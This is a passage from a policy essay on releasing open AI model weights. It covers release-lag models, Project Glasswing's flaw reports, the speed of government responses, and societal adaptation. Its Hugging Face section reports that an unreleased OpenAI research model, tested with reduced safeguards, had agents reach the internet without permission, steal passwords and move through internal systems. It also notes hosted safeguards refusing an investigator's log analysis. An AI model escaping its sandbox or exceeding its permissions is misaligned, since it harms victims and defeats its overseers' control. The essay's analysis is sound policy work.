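Here λ is the group's rate and ρ is the discount rate, which sets how quickly the value of future access falls. The result always rises with λ, so withholding gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when the attackers' rate, λS, is greater than the defenders' rate, λD. In Commey's baseline, λS is 0.95, λD is 0.70 and ρ is 0.35, so attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders get 1.90.

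Even when attackers are faster, the developer may have reason to withhold the weights. The result covers only how attackers and defenders fare relative to each other, and withholding still delays the attackers. If one attack can do more damage than one defender can prevent, that delay may outweigh the harm to defenders.

It also leaves out opportunistic attackers. At the baseline rates, sophisticated attackers have a 61 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year, and defenders have a 50 percent chance. If everyone can run the model, publishing the weights raises both chances to 100 percent, so defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, because their chance rises from near zero to 100 percent.

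How useful the model is to each side also matters. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. Publishing then adds slightly more to attack than to defence, even though most attackers would soon have found a substitute anyway. A developer can't take the weights back if any of these estimates turns out to be wrong.

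Withholding weights is not always safer. If a hostile state already has an equally good model, keeping another one private does not weaken that state, and may deprive defenders of a model they need. The only justification for withholding is then that it stops other attackers.

Commey compared whole policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions about speeds, benefits and harms. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. Commey chose the ranges of assumptions for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32 percent of combinations, and with narrower ones in 8 percent. The exercise mainly shows that no policy is best under all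 reasonable assumptions, and that speed matters no more than the benefits of access do.

### The chance that defenders finish first

In a defender-first release, the developer gives the model to selected defenders for a fixed period, then publishes the weights. The period achieves its purpose only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before publication. Having the model is not enough. Commey gives the chance of success as:

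chance = μ/(μ+λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ))

- μ is the rate at which the selected defenders finish putting protection in place, per year.
- λS is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute, per year.
- τ is the length of the defenders' head start, in years.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before the attackers if publication never happened. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before publication.

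Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders need 4.8 months on average. If attackers need eight months on average, λS is 1.5 a year and the fraction is 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625. If the head start also lasts eight months, or two thirds of a year, the part in brackets is 1 − e^(−2.67) = 0.93. The chance is the product of the two, 58 percent. If the attackers' average wait and the head start are both five months instead, the chance falls to 44 percent.

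| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average wait | Head start | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 58% |
| 4.8 months | 5 months | 5 months | 44% |
| 4.8 months | 5 months | No end | 51% |
| 2.4 months | 5 months | 5 months | 64% |

The last two rows suggest that a developer with a fixed budget would do better to pay people to write and install patches than to keep the weights private for longer. When attackers are fast, never publishing the weights adds only seven percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed adds twenty.

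The eight-month and five-month figures appear to be release lags, and Commey warns against assuming that they equal the time attackers wait. A state that steals the weights doesn't wait for anyone to publish a substitute, and a criminal group may need months after publication before it can use one. Nobody has measured λS, λD or μ for any real group.

The result also depends on the formula's assumption that attackers are equally likely to succeed in any month. With an average wait of eight months, that gives them a 12 percent chance of finding a substitute in the first month alone. When weights are published, by contrast, everyone can download them on the same day. If attackers could get a substitute only that way, and it always arrived after exactly eight months, the defenders' chance would be 1 − e^(−2.5 × 2/3), or 81 percent instead of 58. With a five-month wait, it would be 65 percent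 instead of 44. Much of the danger in the worked example therefore comes from attackers who don't wait for open weights.

### GPT-2

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2's larger versions in 2019 as a safeguard. It published the smallest of the four versions when it announced the model in February, and the others in May, August and November. Before OpenAI had finished, two graduate students published their own replica, which they estimated took about $50,000 worth of computing. A well-funded propagandist could presumably have done the same.

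The main defence OpenAI worked on was a program to recognise GPT-2's writing. By November it caught about 95 percent of the text, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use on its own. In Commey's terms, the period ended before the defenders had finished. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that doesn't show that the delay worked. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, which seems the likelier explanation given how poorly it wrote by later standards.

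### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is a much better test, because the model could do serious damage and defenders had something specific to repair. Anthropic has kept the weights private throughout, so defenders got a head start on other companies' releases. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

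On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. This second group had about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, compared with seven for the first. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, and most of them got no head start.

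The companies that could repair their own software moved quickly. Anthropic's 22 May progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts flaws whether or not they were fixed.

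Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Volunteers maintain much of it, and they have to check each report, write a fix and release it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But most of the reported flaws were still open, so that average would leave out the slowest cases if it counted only finished patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

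The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for withholding them, since publishing the details of an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look. But without them, outsiders couldn't check whether the early findings were as serious as Anthropic said.

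Later details come from Anthropic's public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for May, which include flaws of every severity. The November figures come directly from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects notified | 281 | 680 |
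| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

By November there were also 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed. Outside firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent of those. As Anthropic acknowledges, people had become the bottleneck.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is more critical, counting only 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, less than 1 percent. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck also compares fixes with candidates that nobody has reported yet, which maintainers could hardly have patched. The ledger also omits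 repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products.

VulnCheck has stronger evidence about the burden on maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not security flaws, rated six as minor and have yet to assess nine. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 percent. Every exaggerated report takes time that a volunteer could have spent on a real one. Cornelißen runs a small competing project that checks each finding before reporting it, and says that 80 percent of its 120 findings have been fixed.

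The dashboard also allows a rough estimate of the speed that Commey's formula needs. Between May and November maintainers patched 532 more flaws. The number of unpatched reports rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500, mostly after early September, so the average over those 0.45 years was around 2,300:

patching rate ≈ 532 ÷ (2,300 × 0.45) ≈ 0.5 a year

That is a fifth of Commey's illustrative 2.5. In the eight-month example, it cuts the chance that defenders finish first from 58 percent to 18 percent. The true rate of repair is probably higher, because some reports were duplicates or false alarms and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly, but a patch doesn't protect people until they install it. Large companies repairing their own code were much faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using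 a weaker public model.

VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws doesn't show whether the head start prevented any attacks. VulnCheck found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the main public catalogue, and evidence that attackers had used only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if the programme had worked, because attackers should seldom use flaws that defenders find first and fix before publishing the details. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to compare these flaws with similar ones that nobody reported.

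### Hugging Face's incident response

The open letter's argument that defenders need their own models has one very good example in Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The agent left a log of more than 17,000 actions.

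The safeguards on the hosted models that refused to analyse this log couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The log and the stolen passwords in it never left the company.

GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, but this didn't matter for reading a log. Defenders sometimes need a model that will do the work more than they need the best one. However, Hugging Face only needed a good open-weight model, and it already had one, so the incident doesn't support publishing the weights of Mythos Preview.

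OpenAI's investigation, which Commey summarises, found that the main driver of the attack was an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI had been testing the model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the agents got onto the internet without permission. Keeping the model's weights private didn't protect Hugging Face. This supports the letter's claim that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see, though publishing the weights wouldn't have prevented the break-in either.

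Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency. Commey suggests two ways to prepare for emergencies without publishing more weights. A developer could give vetted organisations a private copy, or a host could offer an emergency mode for identified investigators. A private copy could leak, as LLaMA did, and investigators using an emergency mode would still have to send sensitive evidence to another company.

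Anthropic has since moved towards wider hosted access. In October it opened a "Defense Access" tier for vetted security teams that covers incident response and malware analysis. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 attack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked 46 at this tier and none at the next tier up, which is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. This shows that the tiers can separate attack from defence to some extent, but not whether the safeguards would let through a log like Hugging Face's.

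Defenders can also benefit from a model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service that uses Mythos 5 for defensive work on customers' behalf. This works well for routine code scanning, but Anthropic decides who can use the service and for what.

### Attack and defence in hacking and biology

Attackers and defenders each have some lasting advantages in hacking. An attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, while a defender must deal with all of them. But software companies can search their own code before they release it, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to make software much safer eventually, but considers the present dangerous because finding flaws has become fast while fixing them is still slow.

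If that is right, extra time is most useful during the transition, when many old flaws remain to be fixed. Installing the fixes also becomes more urgent, because each published fix helps attackers work out what was wrong with the old version. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox this way. A hospital whose equipment nobody updates gains little from the head start and may be worse off once the fixes are public.

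Defenders have far fewer options against biological threats. Human immune systems can't be patched like software, and a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed. The United States authorized the first Covid vaccines for emergency use about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses.

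If preparing for a class of engineered viruses takes three years on average, and attackers still need eight months to find a substitute, Commey's formula gives defenders with an eight-month head start a 13 percent chance of finishing first. An unlimited head start raises that chance to 18 percent. These inputs are guesses, but no plausible figure for vaccine production would make a head start of a few months look adequate.

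Some biological defences are faster than vaccines. For example, companies that make custom DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences without a frontier model's weights. Even so, Amodei's example is a much stronger case for keeping a model private than for publishing it after a short delay. The developer would have to hold back the dangerous ability for years, and this would work only while nobody else published a model that had it.

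## Are institutions too slow for this?

A few months' head start was enough for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but it would be far too short to develop a new vaccine. Many people expect governments and international bodies to be too slow to act in that time as well, and the argument from speed depends on their being right. This expectation can be checked against some dates from 2026.

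### When does a response come too late?

A response to a new AI capability protects people only after someone notices the capability, someone with authority decides what to do, people carry out the decision, and the measure starts to work.

response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect

The response comes too late if this total is longer than the preparation time, which runs from a capability's first appearance at the frontier until anyone can use it. For attacks on computer networks at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, the preparation time was probably 211 days, from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

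The stages can overlap, since a bank can start patching while a legislature is still debating. Work done before the capability appeared doesn't add to the total time. For example, a hospital that set up good backups in 2024, before Anthropic built Mythos Preview, had already done part of its response to the model.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The worry that control comes too late is much older than today's AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology but don't know enough about the harm it will do to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the other half: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

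Published weights make the second half of Collingridge's dilemma worse. In his account, control is lost gradually as people come to depend on a technology, and a determined government can still regain it by spending enough. Many countries banned leaded petrol after decades of use, at considerable expense. A developer who publishes weights loses control of them that day, even if nobody has used the model yet, and no later spending can restore it. A closed model can have millions of users and still be easy to withdraw, as Anthropic's customers saw in June.

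The release lag helps with the first half of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects of a new technology usually become clear only once people use it widely. A closed model lets people observe some of those effects while its developer can still switch it off. By the time another company is ready to publish similar weights, testers may have had months to study what such a model can do. Moonshot therefore had far more evidence to draw on when it published K3.1 Pro than OpenAI had with GPT-2 in 2019. But the people who have this knowledge may not control the release. Although the British and American governments could test Mythos Preview, Moonshot decided whether to publish K3.1 Pro.

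Collingridge's advice gives some support to both sides of the dispute over open weights. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later, which is an argument for holding weights back. But he also thought that a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. A few companies with enormous data centres are the kind of system he warned against, and open weights are one of the few things that spread the industry out.

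### The pacing problem

The "pacing problem" is the narrower complaint that law moves more slowly than technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on it by lawyers and ethicists. Andrew Askland's introduction uses the example of privacy, where lawmakers write a rule for existing technology, but by the time it applies, companies are doing something it doesn't describe. Askland argues that people shouldn't simply accept the gap, because judges and regulators can't sensibly apply a principle to facts they have misunderstood.

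The two problems call for different remedies, which can conflict. A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem, but it would worsen Collingridge's dilemma if it passed laws before anyone knew what harm to prevent.

### How long do governments take?

The responses below range from a full statute to a single letter. Gold Eagle is a new American clearinghouse for reports of software flaws.

| Response | Start | Milestone | Time |
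|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | Law proposed, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2025 | 51 months |
| UN framework on AI risks | Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | Target date, November 2027 | 12 months, if countries meet it |
| US three-day patching rule | Directive issued, 10 June 2026 | Deadlines apply, 7 December 2026 | 6 months |
| Gold Eagle | Order signed, 2 June 2026 | Launch, 14 July 2026 | 6 weeks |
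| Joint UK and US test of Kimi K3 | K3 announced, 16 July 2026 | Results published, 23 July 2026 | 1 week |
| US order to Anthropic | Letter arrives, 12 June 2026 | Models switched off, same night | Hours |

Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models two to seven months behind the frontier. The first two responses in the table take longer than seven months, the patching rule takes close to seven, and the rest take well under seven. However, the table mostly covers the time spent deciding and acting. It leaves out much of the time before anyone starts and all of the time a measure needs to have an effect.

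### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act looks very slow by this measure. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The original proposal contained no such duties because it predated ChatGPT by a year and a half, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Even counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the duties took 32 months to begin, more than four times the longest lag.

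But the EU doesn't need a new law for every new model. A statute that took years to draft still applies to each new model on the day it's released. Whether the Act was too slow for Kimi K3 depends on what it already required when Moonshot published the weights in July 2026.

The EU AI Act excuses developers from some documentation duties if they publish their weights under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. By the common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, K3 would pass that threshold after 16 trillion tokens, about as much text as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Reinforcement learning would add more operations, so K3 is probably above the threshold. On paper, a developer that puts such a model on the European market must test it, reduce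 serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, six days after K3's weights came out. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but it is too late for that with K3 because the weights are already public. The useful part of the Act is the testing it requires before publication, but developers don't need the Commission's permission to publish.

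Other parts of the Act have fallen behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards they depend on weren't ready.

### The United Nations' one-year target

Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. If open models stay two to seven months behind closed ones, by November 2027 anyone will be able to download models as good as the best closed ones of April to September 2027, so negotiators would be writing rules for abilities that nobody has seen yet.

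Countries seldom complete a treaty within a year. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals responsible, in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989, and people regard it as a quick success. The UN General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. A framework can be much looser than a treaty, so countries could more plausibly agree on one within a year, but a framework that loose may not bind anyone.

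### Testing Kimi K3 in a week

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint test of K3 four days before its weights came out, so anyone who read the results knew roughly what to expect. The institutes measured how well K3 could attack and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build working attacks.

They could do very little about it in four days, though. Neither institute had the power to delay Moonshot, and a company that had neglected its security for years could not fix it in that time. The test made noticing fast, but noticing is only the first of the four stages. The test was also possible only because Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights. The UK institute's comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 came out 34 days after the K3.1 Pro weights.

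### Gold Eagle

Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed the order that created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026) connects Gold Eagle with concern over how quickly new models find software flaws. The clearinghouse opened on 14 July, day 98 of the 211 days of preparation time, which is very fast for a new government programme.

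The order asks Gold Eagle to coordinate scanning for flaws, check the findings, and help prioritize patches and get them to users. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* explains that government agencies, open-source projects and companies that run critical infrastructure are meant to share what AI models find. The Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, has close ties to banks, and some large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

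A month after the clearinghouse launched, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that its value was still unclear. Participation is voluntary, and most people who find a flaw will still report it directly to whoever maintains the software. Reports to the clearinghouse go through a system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing software flaws, said the group there lacks the money to hire enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of a company that sells AI coding security, saw no need for the programme.

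Telling people about new patches attracted the most support of Gold Eagle's planned jobs, though Stamos argued that Congress had already given that role to another agency. The government knows which flaws foreign spies and criminal gangs are likely to want, so it can tell companies what to patch first. It can also suggest other protections to operators of old industrial systems that can't be patched. Giving this advice wouldn't require Gold Eagle to process every report in the country.

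Some companies may have good reason to stay away from the clearinghouse. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank which submits its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A law protecting such reports might encourage more of them, but getting a law through Congress takes longer than launching a clearinghouse.

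Private groups moved just as quickly. Within a few months, IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard had all started their own projects to coordinate repairs. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) also lists initiatives by American states. By September, companies could report a flaw to several places, but there was no settled order for doing so.

### Three days to install a patch

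The American government can also give orders to its own agencies. On 10 June the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a directive on how fast federal agencies must fix software flaws. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and attacks on unpatched software.

The deadline for American government agencies to fix a security flaw depends on how many of four conditions it meets: the affected machine is open to the internet, attackers are already using the flaw, they can automate the attack, and the attack gives them full control. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for the government, took six days to announce matching rules for those services.

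Agencies had until 7 December, 33 days after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, to adopt these deadlines. Even a response that CISA could order without consulting Congress therefore took full effect slightly too late, though some agencies probably complied earlier.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the three-day deadline extremely aggressive and points out that it assumes a patch or workaround already exists, which is often not the case. Cybersecurity Dive cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that patches came out an average of seven days after attacks had begun. Organisations can't prevent those attacks by installing patches faster.

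Other organisations take much longer than three days. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports results from Verizon's annual study of security breaches, which looked at more than 13,000 breaches in 2025. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that CISA knew attackers were using, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Since most of the flaws were never fully fixed, the 43-day median presumably covers only the repairs that organisations finished.

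A 43-day delay can fit within the preparation time. To protect an organisation with that median delay before 4 November, a software maker had to release its patch by 22 September. Microsoft and Mozilla could do that for many of their own flaws. Most open-source maintainers couldn't, since by early November they had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how some programmes that collect reports of flaws, including curl's, closed because they received more reports than people could handle.

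### Which responses can be quick?

The quick responses of 2026 mostly came from bodies that already had the staff and the legal power to act. The institutes had testers and test networks ready before Moonshot announced K3. The Commerce Department could send Anthropic a letter because Congress had given it power over exports years earlier. A country can therefore respond faster by paying for staff even when they have little to do in a quiet year, and dismissing them can slow it down. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Trump administration had already cut CISA heavily and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure companies, and Stamos wanted it to rebuild those partnerships instead of starting something new.

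Responses are slow when thousands of organisations have to act, or when machines have to be replaced. A software company can write one patch, but each hospital has to install it, and may first need a scanner's manufacturer to confirm that the scanner will still work. Some factories run equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists. Stricter deadlines don't increase the number of technicians available to do this work.

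Vaccines fit the formula badly because developers can't start designing one when they learn that models can help engineer a virus. They have to wait until they have the virus itself. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready 100 days after scientists identify a new threat. That would be much faster than for Covid, but people would still be catching the disease throughout those 100 days, and for longer in countries that received their doses late. The preparation time is useful only for general measures such as extra vaccine factories, better ventilation and checks on DNA orders.

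AISI draws a modest conclusion from its own estimate of the lag, repeating advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to get basic security in order and use AI for defence. Organisations can start on both immediately, without knowing which model will come next.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes the world when people use it, and that adoption is far slower than progress in the laboratory. They think people who argue from speed should therefore look at the pace of adoption instead.

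"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and the first users try them out. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology, which can take decades. Factory owners could buy electric motors by the 1890s, but many gained little until they redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around the motors, some thirty or forty years later.

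Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier helped compile a list of about 50 systems that use statistics to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple methods that were decades old, although researchers had long since developed more powerful ones.

Narayanan's slides in *AI Normal Technology* report that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If change comes this slowly, legislatures have years to deal with effects on jobs, schools and hospitals, and a gap of a few months between open and closed models hardly matters.

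*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, though newer technologies spread faster. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the delay between rich and poor countries getting new technologies has shrunk, while the difference in how widely people use them has grown. Copying weights could have a similar effect, with a model reaching every country on the day of its release but changing very little in most of them.

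However, these lags may be a poor guide to how fast the next model will spread, because they measure how long a country took to start using a technology at all. A company that has built its work around one AI model can often switch to a better one by changing a setting. Hosting companies were selling access to Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, and Mozilla was using Mythos Preview within weeks. The figure for working hours also comes from a survey in 2024, when models could do much less.

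*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will be slow to spread, along with five other claims in the essay it responds to. One reason to take this seriously is that employees don't always wait for their organisation's approval. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient years before the hospital approves one.

### Does adoption slow attackers down?

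An attacker can use a model without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. No committee has to approve the purchase, and no regulator has to certify the result. A tool that fails nine times in ten may still be useful to an attacker, but a hospital couldn't accept that failure rate. The frictions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore slow defenders much more than attackers.

Attackers began using AI early. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets, and that the model carried out most of the operation. Both cases involved a closed model, so Anthropic could ban the accounts.

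The OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no criminal organisation behind it. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with a downloaded model cost about $1,000 each. According to Cybersecurity Dive, hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack within minutes. This is good evidence that attackers can use new abilities quickly, but it doesn't show how many are doing so with downloaded models.

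Verizon's figures can't settle that either. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31 percent of the breaches it studied, up from 20 percent a year before. But the data end in October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview, and many things besides AI could have caused the rise.

Criminals also have bottlenecks that a better model doesn't remove. CyberScoop reports that 88 percent of the breaches were for money. Among victims of ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, 69 percent said they hadn't paid, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to about $140,000. A gang that breaks into twice as many companies still has to persuade them to pay and then launder the money. This somewhat supports the idea that human organisations limit the harm, even on the attackers' side, but it isn't a reason to worry less about a government that wants to shut down a power grid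 or a group that wants to kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect work gradually because adoption is slow, but their argument about misuse doesn't rely on slow adoption, as they make clear in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). They argue that making society more resilient to misuse works better than restricting access to models. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single point of control, whereas resilience distributes the defences. Evidence that criminals adopt AI quickly therefore doesn't refute their main argument about misuse.

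But their alternative also needs institutions that can act quickly. They warn that policymakers must invest heavily in resilience or face pressure for extraordinary measures later. A government too slow to regulate model weights may also be too slow to make those investments, such as replacing the computers in its hospitals. In a guide to their views on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they write that institutions will also have to "react nimbly" to effects that nobody can foresee.

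### Using the time to adapt

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested a way to combine the two approaches in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). When an ability first appears, only a few companies can afford to produce it, but costs then fall until almost anyone can. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, and argues that governments should spend it preparing for wide access instead of trying to prevent that access indefinitely. On this view, a longer release lag is valuable only if people use the extra time to prepare.

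*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what preparation could involve. It traces harm through five steps: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, that use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider consequences. Withholding weights and training a model to refuse requests act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those two as given and acts on the other three.

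Suppose a gang uses a downloaded model against a hospital. "Avoidance" makes the attempt less likely, for example by making arrest more likely. "Defence" makes an attempt less likely to succeed, which is where patches belong. "Remedy" limits the damage after a successful attack, so that doctors can work from backups and treat patients the same day. In simplified form:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

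If open-weight models tripled the number of attempted attacks, but defenders halved both the chance that each attempt succeeds and the damage from each success, total harm would still fall by a quarter (3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The numbers are invented, but they show why defenders don't have to match the attackers' progress at any single step.

Backups also help with the timing, because they work against attacks that nobody predicted. A patch has to arrive before someone exploits a particular flaw, but a hospital can practise working without its computers at any time, and that practice will help whether the attacker uses Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stolen password or a disgruntled employee.

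Bernardi and colleagues regard this as a complement to controls on models. They expect those controls to weaken as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 used. Bernardi and colleagues also note that some adaptation happens by itself, but that planning and effort usually help. For example, fewer pedestrians die on British roads than in the past partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not just because people learned to look out for cars.

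*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes that experts in each dangerous field lead this work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has scientific advisers who regularly review how new technologies affect its treaty. If such bodies exchanged information with the institutes that test AI, problems would come to light sooner. Özcan and colleagues also want common standards for releasing weights. They admit that these will take time, but warn that the chance to design safe openness is quickly disappearing.

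It is hard to tell whether a society is becoming more resilient, since a year without disasters could be luck. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring the capacities that should help a country cope with shocks from AI, as researchers already do for natural disasters. For hospitals, a government could start by counting how many have restored their systems from a backup in the past year.

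### When adaptation is too slow

Adaptation can do little about some harms. An engineered virus is the clearest case, and data theft is a smaller one. A hospital can restore its patients' records from a backup, but the thieves still have their copies. Bernardi and colleagues themselves mention fake sexual images of real people and AI-generated images of child abuse as harms that open models have already caused. Courts can punish the person responsible and websites can remove copies, but neither undoes the harm to the victim.

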